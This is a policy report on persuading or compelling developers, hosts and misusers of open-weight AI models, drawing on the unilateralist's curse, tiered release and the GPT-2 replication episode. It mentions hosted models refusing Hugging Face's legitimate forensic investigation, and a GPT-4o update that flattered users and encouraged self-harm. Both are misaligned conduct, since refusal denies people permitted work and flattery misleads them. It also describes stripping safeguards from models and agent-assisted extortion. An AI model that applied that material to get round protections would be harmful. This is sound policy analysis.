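# Engaging non-state actors who misuse or openly release powerful AI systems

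## Who the actors are and why open release is hard to reverse

A non-state actor is a person, company or group that does not act as part of a government, though a government may have power over it. Private companies train the best-known AI models, and some release models in full, so anyone can download, alter or abuse them. Engaging such actors means trying to persuade or compel them not to publish a model, to publish it later or with fewer dangerous abilities, or not to use it for harm. Methods range from private conversations and public pledges to bans, prosecutions and safeguards (technical measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm). Which methods might work depends largely on who the actor is and whether the model has already left its developer's servers.

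### Weights and servers

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it without further help from the people who trained it.

Some developers keep their models' weights private. ChatGPT and Claude, for example, run on company servers, and users reach them through a website or a program. The company can log what people ask, filter the answers, close an account or replace the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can no longer control or see what users do with it, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency. The developer cannot withdraw access or moderate use on someone else's machine.

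*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from a single site. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a better version and hope that people switched.

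Open-weight models also appeal to users largely because the developer no longer controls them. A hospital or a bank can use one without sending its data to anyone. When OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that stores and distributes models, Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation. Advanced hosted models mistook the reverse engineering for an attack and refused to help, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts. People who publish weights often have reasons like these in mind, so treating publication as misconduct probably won't work with them.

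### Developers, modifiers, hosts and misusers

An open-weight developer trains a model and publishes its weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, did this with Kimi K3. By the company's own account, the model trails the best from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some hosted models on certain tasks. Publishing gives up revenue, since anyone with enough hardware can run the model without paying Moonshot. In return, Chinese developers have gained trust, worldwide adoption and a brand, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). They also want outside programmers to build on their models and are seeking customers abroad, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. So Moonshot has a good deal to lose: foreign business, its standing among programmers, and the tolerance of two governments, one that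 could sanction it and another that has drafted export controls on advanced models.

Other people then alter the published weights and often publish the result, a modified model. Many modifications are harmless, such as training on a new language. Others remove the safeguards, and 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) puts numbers on the people who do this. Between January 2024 and March 2026 at least 1,055 producers put models without safeguards on Hugging Face, and at least 1,011 redistributors repackaged such models, mostly into smaller files that run on home computers. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Some 61% of them had published exactly one model, which looks more like curiosity than a campaign. (An AI classifier sorted the entries and nobody checked its work against human judgement, so the figures are approximate.)

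Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote a popular program that automates the removal, and his reasons are political. He told NPR in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in." He also thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. He is already working to keep his tool available in case hosts take such models down, so a threat to his access would not surprise him and might well confirm his view. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a modified model from a volunteer developer, and 10a Labs found 73 versions of it repackaged by other accounts. Venice has paying customers and a reputation to protect, so it is easier to pressure than Weidmann.

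A model host stores models and offers them for download. Hugging Face hosts over 2 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. The company wants programmers to gather on its site and sells subscriptions to organisations, and it can lose the goodwill of both. A host can also lose its means of taking payment. Civitai, which hosts image models, banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people because payment processors pressed it to, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hosts vary in how much they police the models they store. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, identified 11,598 language models without safeguards on Hugging Face and found that the host had flagged 16.52% of them with a label on the model's page.

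Misusers are people or groups who use an AI system to harm others, and most of the detailed evidence about them comes from hosted models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to break into networks and steal data, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals and emergency services. He threatened to publish the data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. He stood to lose his accounts, income and liberty. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and passed technical traces to partners. It could do this because the requests had gone through its servers. A developer cannot see requests to a model running on a criminal's own computer, so the shortage of equally detailed cases involving open-weight models is weak evidence about how common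 such misuse is.

Makers of sexual deepfakes want images of particular people, for themselves or for sale, and depend on anonymity. When Civitai announced its ban, users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media counted more than 5,000. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

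Evidence on extremists is thinner. WXXI News reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, came across a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used a model without safeguards to research an attack on a building in the United States. This boast shows interest but not ability. Such a person is motivated by ideology and fears losing secrecy. Influence-for-hire firms, which run propaganda campaigns for paying clients, behave more like ordinary businesses. They want fees, and they can lose both clients and accounts if they are exposed.

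### Outside state control, by degrees

All of these actors live under some government, and some answer to it quite directly. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Anthropic took both models offline altogether because screening users was complicated. China controls its developers at least as closely. Under an interim rule that came with its draft export controls, they must register certain transfers of AI technology abroad before making them. Anonymous uploaders answer to governments least directly, because a government has to identify them before it can order them to do anything.

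States also have less control over model files than over companies. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that China bans Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

Hackers who work for a state are outside the scope of this report, since influencing them means dealing with their government. For example, Anthropic found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, with the wages intended to fund the country's weapons programmes. Responding to that is a matter for diplomacy and sanctions between states. Private contractors that a state pays or protects are a borderline case. Their owners, staff and any other clients respond to ordinary pressures, but an official gives them their orders and may also give them immunity.

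### The path of one file

Microsoft's speech model VibeVoice turns a script into up to 90 minutes of conversation in as many as four voices. Microsoft built it on Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so VibeVoice derives from an earlier release that Microsoft did not control either.

Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, *VibeVoice* (2025). A larger version followed a day later. Before upload, a developer can refuse to publish for any reason or release in stages, and a host can decline the file. A developer that wants to publish but keep some control can gate the download. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains that each person who wants gated data must accept the owner's terms and share contact details, which the owner can retrieve as a list. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*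 describes the equivalent for whole collections of models, where an organisation grants or rejects each request. A gate lets the owner refuse access and keep a record of who received it, but it cannot stop an approved user from passing the file on. Some developers release models without a host, as the French company Mistral AI did with Mixtral 8x7b. It used BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another and no central party can block the transfer.

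Hugging Face counts how often people download each model, and a tag on a modified model records which model it was made from. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses both to measure how widely people adopt open models. The tag is sometimes missing, and neither measure shows what people do with a model after they download it.

On 4 September, ten days after the first release, Microsoft deleted the larger model from Hugging Face and took down the code. It explained the next day that it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent." But a volunteer had saved the code about two days before the deletion and had also backed up the models, as he noted in *VibeVoice* (2025), a package he published on a public index of Python software. Someone else uploaded the weights to Hugging Face again, and Vladiussion's *VibeVoice* is a duplicate of that re-upload. Another re-uploader,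 in *VibeVoice 7B*, invites any rights holder who disagrees with his reading of the licence to send a complaint to Hugging Face. At this stage, about the only way left to withdraw the model is for the host to remove the copies one by one. The grounds for a complaint are also doubtful, because Microsoft had used the MIT licence, which permits redistribution.

Microsoft's withdrawal was only partial. Its page still links to the weights of a smaller version, and in December it published a new speech-generating model from the same family. A faster withdrawal might not have worked either. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, Microsoft researchers deleted another model, WizardLM 2, within hours of releasing it in 2024 because they had missed a required safety test, but several people had already downloaded it.

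No one needs permission to modify an openly released model. audio-cpp's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* offers a compressed version of the larger model that needs about 13.3 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and generates speech several times faster than playback speed. Such compression is a large part of why models survive removal. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 models without safeguards, about 2.4 for each. When Hugging Face removed one account responsible for 936 of the copies, 10a Labs found that versions of those models persisted elsewhere. The copies are unevenly distributed, though. One producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of them, more than nine each, while the other models average fewer than two. An obscure model may well disappear when its page is removed. Even the surviving VibeVoice duplicate had only three downloads in the month shown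 on its page.

The last step is local use, where people run the model on their own hardware and the developer can no longer monitor it. VibeVoice's model card lists forbidden uses, including imitating a person's voice without recorded consent. It also mentions logging requests to detect abuse, but a copy running offline cannot send those logs to the developer.

Local use can become visible to outsiders in two ways. First, some owners leave their machines open to the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied such machines for 293 days and found thousands of them, with safeguards explicitly removed in hundreds of cases, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). Second, NTIA notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal means such as takedown requests are more effective.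 The larger VibeVoice has about 9 billion weights. Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion, which at one byte per weight requires some 2,000 gigabytes for the weights alone. Few people own hardware like that, so most users would have to rent it from a company that can refuse them.

### Four ways to influence an actor

Dialogue and public pledges are attempts to change what the actor wants. They suit a developer that cares about its reputation better than they suit Weidmann, who has thought about the question and reached the opposite answer.

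One can change an actor's access to file hosting, payment services, accounts on hosted models and training chips. The usual difficulty is displacement, in which the actor or activity moves to another model, host or country after one route closes. For example, deepfake models moved from Civitai to Hugging Face.

A third way is to change what the actor is allowed to do, through licences, criminal law, sanctions or rules on publication. These measures require a person or company that can be identified and reached, so they work well against Moonshot or Venice.ai but poorly against a pseudonymous uploader.

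The remaining way is to change what the model can do, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Only this approach affects everyone who later obtains the file, including people nobody has identified, though they can undo many safeguards by modifying the model. The developer has to do this before publication, so someone usually has to persuade, pressure or oblige it to do so.

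## How independent release decisions add up

Asking a developer to hold back its weights means asking it to give up the benefits of publishing them. For a start-up such as Moonshot, these include trust and customers abroad, as well as free labour from programmers who test and extend the model as they build on it. The developer can probably recruit some of these programmers later.

Cheap open models also put pressure on rivals' prices. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of running one long simulated cyberattack with different models. At the developers' advertised prices, the attack cost about $85 with either of two hosted Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with V4-Pro from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Companies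 that sell chips or cloud computing also have a reason to want cheap models, since every copy needs hardware.

Some developers publish models out of conviction. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) looked at the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025. One came from a company whose mission is to open the most advanced models to everyone, another came from a company working towards artificial general intelligence, and a third seemed to be mainly an attempt to get good performance at low cost.

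A developer that publishes a model loses revenue and control. AISI ran the open models it tested through companies other than their developers, so Z.ai and DeepSeek presumably earned nothing from the work. The developer's name also stays attached to the model after the developer can no longer correct it.

Many companies therefore publish some models and sell access to others. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5, a hosted model, two days later. On the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. These companies already withhold some models when that benefits them commercially, so doing it for safety would be a smaller change for them than for a company that publishes its flagship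 models.

### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful models would still be released too often even if money played no part and every developer cared only about the public good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains the reason, which applies to any action that several people can each take alone. Each person judges whether the action would do good on balance, and their judgements differ. The most optimistic person acts, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group, however low the average is. For example, many people in mid-nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

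If each of N developers independently publishes with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose releasing a model would do net harm, with a true value of −1. No developer knows this value, so each makes its own estimate, with a random error drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and publishes if the estimate is above 0. This requires an error above 1, which happens 16% of the time.

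So a single developer would publish this harmful model with probability 16%. With two developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 29%. It is 50% with four and 82% with ten. If someone persuades one of the ten to abstain regardless of its estimate, the chance falls only to 79%. Six of the ten would have to abstain to bring it down to 50%, and nine to bring it back to 16%.

Asking all ten to be more careful works much better. In this example, if they share a standard of publishing only when their own estimate exceeds about 1.12, each has a 1.7% chance of publishing, and the chance that at least one does is back at 16%, the same as if nine had abstained. The public loses very little, because if the true value were +1, at least one of the ten would still publish more than 99% of the time.

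Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best shared threshold for acting when harmful and beneficial initiatives are equally likely beforehand. It is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. An agent can apply such a threshold without talking to anyone if it can guess how many others face the same choice. It imagines that everyone else has decided against acting and estimates what the action would be worth in that case.

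"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" says that people are unlikely to correct for the curse often through their own reasoning, and it suggests simpler methods, such as sharing evidence, following existing law or custom, or holding a vote. Biology offers a precedent for collective restraint. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. But those scientists belonged to one profession, mostly in one country, whereas open-weight developers are commercial rivals in several countries. If each developer defers only to its own national law, the curse reappears between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. A vote among companies able to publish a dangerous model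 would also lean towards publication, because it would exclude those that had judged it unwise to build one.

History offers some support for people who act alone. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that more conformity would not clearly have improved the historical record. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies pressed so hard for conformity that a bias towards acting alone may have been a useful correction. Companies that gain customers and prestige by publishing do not seem to face comparable pressure, so the historical case for acting alone seems weaker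 for open-weight developers than for whistleblowers.

### Where the assumptions fail

The ten developers in the example make independent mistakes, but real developers read the same research, run many of the same tests and watch what happens after one another's releases. If half the variance in each estimate came from an error that all ten shared, the 82% chance of a release would fall to about 54%. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would be 16%, the same as for a single developer. Persuasion is also more valuable than in the example, because a company that publicly holds back may change other companies' minds.

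The example also assumes that all ten can produce the model, but near the frontier far fewer can. AISI tested only two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, as candidates for the strongest at cyberattacks when they were released. With two developers, persuading one of them not to release cuts the chance of release from 29% to 16%. A year or two later, when many more companies can train an equivalent model, persuading one achieves little. This is a reason to concentrate on whichever open-weight developer is ahead and approach it before the others catch up.

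Commercial motives make the release of a harmful model more likely. Suppose publishing earns each developer a private benefit worth 0.5 on the same scale, so it publishes whenever its estimate is above −0.5. One developer then publishes the harmful model 31% of the time, and at least one of ten does so more than 97% of the time. Developers also differ in how thoroughly they check for danger. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. They also point out that a company can freely publish a model after minimal evaluation, even if another company would consider that model too dangerous.

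The assumption that one release is enough is only roughly true. The irreversible spread that Casper and colleagues describe gives good reason for it, but an obscure file may disappear, and later releases can add to the danger by making an existing ability cheaper. On AISI's figures, V4-Pro was weaker than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks but cost about one-fortieth as much to run. Restraint by the second developer may therefore still be useful after the first has published.

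### Marginal risk

A developer can accept all of this and still argue that its own model adds little. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend estimating it by testing a model against existing tools and hosted models. If the model only reproduces what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, its added risk is minimal. They say that most evaluations still fail to make this comparison systematically. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, so an open-weight developer helped to write it.)

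The comparison guards against false alarms. A model that only explains what any textbook explains is no new danger, even if the transcript looks alarming. But the result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. If a hosted model can already write a working attack, its provider can notice the person asking and close the account. An open model with the same ability gives that person the ability without the supervision, so treating the two as equivalent understates what the release adds.

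A second difficulty is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose a release counts as acceptable if it raises the existing risk by no more than 5%. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each add the full 5% raise the risk by 63%, although no developer has broken the rule. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and ask developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. But they also scale checks to how a model compares with the best hosted models, with lighter checks for those well below. A developer can therefore qualify for lighter checks by waiting for hosted models to improve, even though its own model is just as capable as before. The framework's "red lines", which describe unacceptable outcomes in absolute terms, would catch such a model if developers applied them strictly.

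Fixing the baseline at a particular date would stop the drift, but almost every new model would eventually look dangerous by comparison, including many that added nothing. Reporting comparisons with both the fixed and the moving baseline seems more informative than reporting either alone.

### Restraint as delay

If another company will eventually publish an equivalent model, holding one back only delays its public availability, and the delay is shorter when there are more competitors. Suppose nine rivals work independently, and each would take 18 months on average to publish an equivalent model, with a chance of doing so that stays constant over time. The first of these models would then appear after two months on average. With only two rivals, it would take nine months on average.

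Defenders already have some time to prepare, because the strongest models are hosted and open models lag behind them. Researchers usually estimate the gap by finding the hosted models whose results an open model matches and counting the months between the release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, and AISI has made its own estimates for cyberattacks.

| Source | Published | What it compares | Gap |
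|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where a complete attack involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer such networks, and these lack the active defenders a real attacker might face.

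In earlier internal tests of models released from January to September 2025, AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months and concluded that the gap was narrowing. Epoch later estimated a longer gap, which doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's finding because the two groups use different tests. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading US models in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

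Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, and suggests that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference might come from outside companies running the open models badly. Developers' own figures need similar care. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) recounts Z.ai's report that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. Epoch's broader cyber index, however, puts the model half a year behind. Around six months seems a fair working estimate of the lag in cyber ability. These results don't measure the lag in biology or other dangerous fields.

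The release of GLM-5.3 gives some idea of what defenders can do with the time a delay gives them. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to scan the code of volunteer-run software projects. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by Z.ai's own count, its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have a continuing registration requirement for their models most capable of exploiting flaws.

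Two weeks is a short time to find and fix software flaws. Programmers have to write each fix and users have to install it, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. So defenders gain less from finding flaws faster if installation stays slow. Z.ai could probably have given them more time by delaying the release longer. Epoch still ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model at cyber tasks in mid-October, about seven weeks after the delay ended, which suggests that a rival's release would not have made a longer delay pointless.

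### The dispute over openness in 2026

Three weeks before Z.ai's announcement, more than 200 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open weights. The signatories argue that open models let small firms and public bodies use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

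Most of the prominent signatories have something to gain. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers. Hugging Face distributes model files, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on them. Venice, which commissioned a model without safeguards, also signed, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta, which keep some of their best models private. Anthropic did not sign. That doesn't show what it wants, though a company that sells only hosted models would benefit from limits on free competitors. These interests don't make anyone's arguments wrong, but they make the number of signatures poor evidence about the risk.

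The signatories' best safety argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since hosted models refused to help with its investigation and an open one did the job. But a trusted-access programme like the one Z.ai ran for two weeks can also give defenders a capable model. The deeper disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. The signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Özcan and colleagues answer that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. Waiting is acceptable for most software because a vendor can withdraw a bad version. Released weights can't be withdrawn, so harm may be demonstrated too late to change the decision. This favours asking for evidence before release when a model's abilities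 are plainly dangerous.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues against restriction for a different reason. Limiting access without offering a supervised alternative, he says, moves activity out of sight, such as to foreign providers and private machines. He also stresses the harm to countries with little AI infrastructure. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs, so for much of the world an open model that runs on ordinary servers is one of the few ways to have AI under local control.

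His evidence for displacement is indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. People do evade limits on chips and workplace software, but neither example involves a restriction on model weights. Evasion also doesn't show that a restriction failed, because making access slower and more expensive still causes delay. The claim looks strongest for a restriction in a single country, because developers elsewhere would keep publishing.

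Tiered release is meant to provide options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues want the degree of openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. Developers publish green models in full, release yellow models in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of red models. Tse and colleagues want the limits set lower than for hosted models, because developers must assume that a skilled team will modify the weights to get the most dangerous performance out of them.

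The middle tier helps counter the unilateralist's curse because outside testers work with the model while the developer can still withdraw it. The developer learns whether others share its optimism before it does something irreversible. But if every developer sorts its own models, the most optimistic one will still classify a yellow model as green. Developers would have to adopt the same limits, or let someone else apply them, to get the effect of the higher bar in the worked example.

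## Dialogue with developers, hackers and armed groups

Developers are unlikely to settle on the same limits unless someone talks to them. Dialogue here means direct conversation that aims at voluntary restraint and carries no penalty for refusing. It can give people information they lacked, such as evidence that their model is weaker or more dangerous than they thought. It can also change how they expect others to see them. A developer who worries that a delay will look timid may feel differently after hearing that its peers would respect the delay. Finally, dialogue can convince people that a rule exists and that others are keeping it. This is probably its most useful effect against the unilateralist's curse, because a stricter limit shared by ten developers does far more good than one developer's abstention.

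Dialogue can work only if the other side has someone who can be reached, has authority over the people holding the model file or carrying out the attacks, and would gain from restraint. Anyone can find a company's chief executive, who can usually stop a release. The administrator of an anonymous chat channel is harder to identify and may have no power over its members.

### The student who withheld his copy of GPT-2

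In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, from 124 million weights to about 1.5 billion, and OpenAI at first published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the second size in May and the third in August, which it called staged release.

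Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, set out to rebuild the largest version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimates that this took him around 200 hours and cost €600 to €800. Google lent him the expensive specialised chips he needed through a free research programme. In June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to." He had already published a smaller version, which was still slightly larger than any OpenAI had released by then.

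OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. Three of its staff talked with him for about an hour. Their openness and the extent of the company's internal debate impressed him but didn't convince him. He then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns, even mistaken ones. Overriding OpenAI would weaken that habit. This argument changed Leahy's mind, though it had little to do with GPT-2. Six days after setting out his reasons for publishing, he announced that he would not publish, although he still held most of his earlier views about the model.

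His copy also turned out to be poor, as he admitted in a follow-up post, *Addendum*, after OpenAI helped him evaluate it. On a measure of how badly a model predicts text, GPT-2 scored 18.67 on one standard test and his copy scored 43.79. On another, the scores were 8.63 and 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had published. He withheld it anyway, partly because he thought the faults were easy to fix and someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model.

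Leahy gave up very little, and a cynic could say that withholding the model made him look better than publishing a faulty one would have. But he wrote that discovering the faults had at first made him more inclined to publish, since most of the safety worries no longer applied. The attention of a famous company doesn't explain his decision very well either, because he was still unconvinced after talking to OpenAI. The person who persuaded him worked somewhere else and had no product to protect. An outsider may therefore sometimes be a better messenger than the company that wants the restraint, though one case can't establish this.

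The circumstances were unusually favourable to dialogue. Leahy published under his own name, controlled the file, set a release date several weeks away and asked people to argue with him. A developer who announces and uploads a model on the same afternoon leaves no time for discussion before release.

### The copy that came out anyway

In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a model of the largest size, and the company concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible." A team at Brown University published a model of that size later that month.

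In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience in language modelling replicated GPT-2. They adapted another group's published code and used about $50,000 worth of computing time provided by Google. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. They argued that the work was easy enough for many others to repeat, whereas OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 relied on replication being hard. They also thought that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

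Shlegeris's argument only partly answers this. Shlegeris wants people to hold back a harmless model to build a habit that will matter later, but the Brown students thought holding back also did immediate harm. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Persuading someone who believes this takes evidence about defence as well as an appeal to good habits.

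The students tried several times to reach the researchers behind GPT-2 at OpenAI with technical questions, but never succeeded. OpenAI, for its part, complained that it was often unclear whom to approach in other organisations, and that such conversations meant talking candidly about proprietary systems. This seems like a missed opportunity, although the students' reasons for publishing suggest that a conversation might well not have stopped them. A developer that wants others to hold back could at least name a person who answers messages from people replicating its work.

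Dialogue can prevent the release of a powerful AI system only if it persuades every group able to publish it. Suppose there are six such groups, and dialogue has a 90% chance of dissuading each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes is still 47%. Reducing it to 10% would require a success rate above 98% with each group.

The groups influenced one another. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a staged release similar to OpenAI's for their own model, Grover. Hugging Face kept its largest GPT-2-based model private, and AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a smaller version of its model. All three could have published more, so OpenAI's example may have achieved more than its private conversations did. It's hard to know how much the example mattered, because each group also had its own reasons for holding back.

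OpenAI published its largest model in November, nine months after announcing it. OpenAI said in its release note that others had published larger models since August but that it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If Leahy's copy had been as good as he first believed, his restraint would have delayed public access by about two months, from 1 July until the Brown model appeared.

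OpenAI's partners used the nine months for research. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2, and the largest version's text scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. This was a reason not to publish, though extremists could already do the same with the smaller versions. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

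OpenAI's staff monitored forums where people organise disinformation and abuse, and found some of them discussing how to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues attribute this to press coverage of the initial announcement. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding, so nothing seems to have come of it. But a public warning about a dangerous model also advertises it, which is a reason to begin this kind of dialogue in private.

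Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. That seems about right. GPT-2 shows that people can agree to hold a model back, but that doing so achieves little once two students with borrowed computers can replicate it.

### How long persuasion lasts

About a year after withholding his model, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-2's much larger successor, GPT-3, and publish the result. According to the history on its website, the group released two families of models in 2021 and another model in early 2022 that was for a time the largest open-source language model.

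In a post that InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy, EleutherAI defended its plans by arguing that researchers without much money needed access to large models to study their safety. It also claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper describing it, because the paper showed that the method was simple and worked. EleutherAI added that well-funded groups were already building their own versions, and that the people most likely to do serious harm would get the technology anyway. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whether or not his group released a model.

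This was only a partial reversal. Leahy had come to think that researchers should respect safety concerns about future, more dangerous models, and EleutherAI still accepted that some models should stay private. It said that it would not release an unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. But Leahy had changed his view of which models were too dangerous to release. GPT-3 had existed for a while without a catastrophe, so the group felt confident that models of that size weren't catastrophically dangerous.

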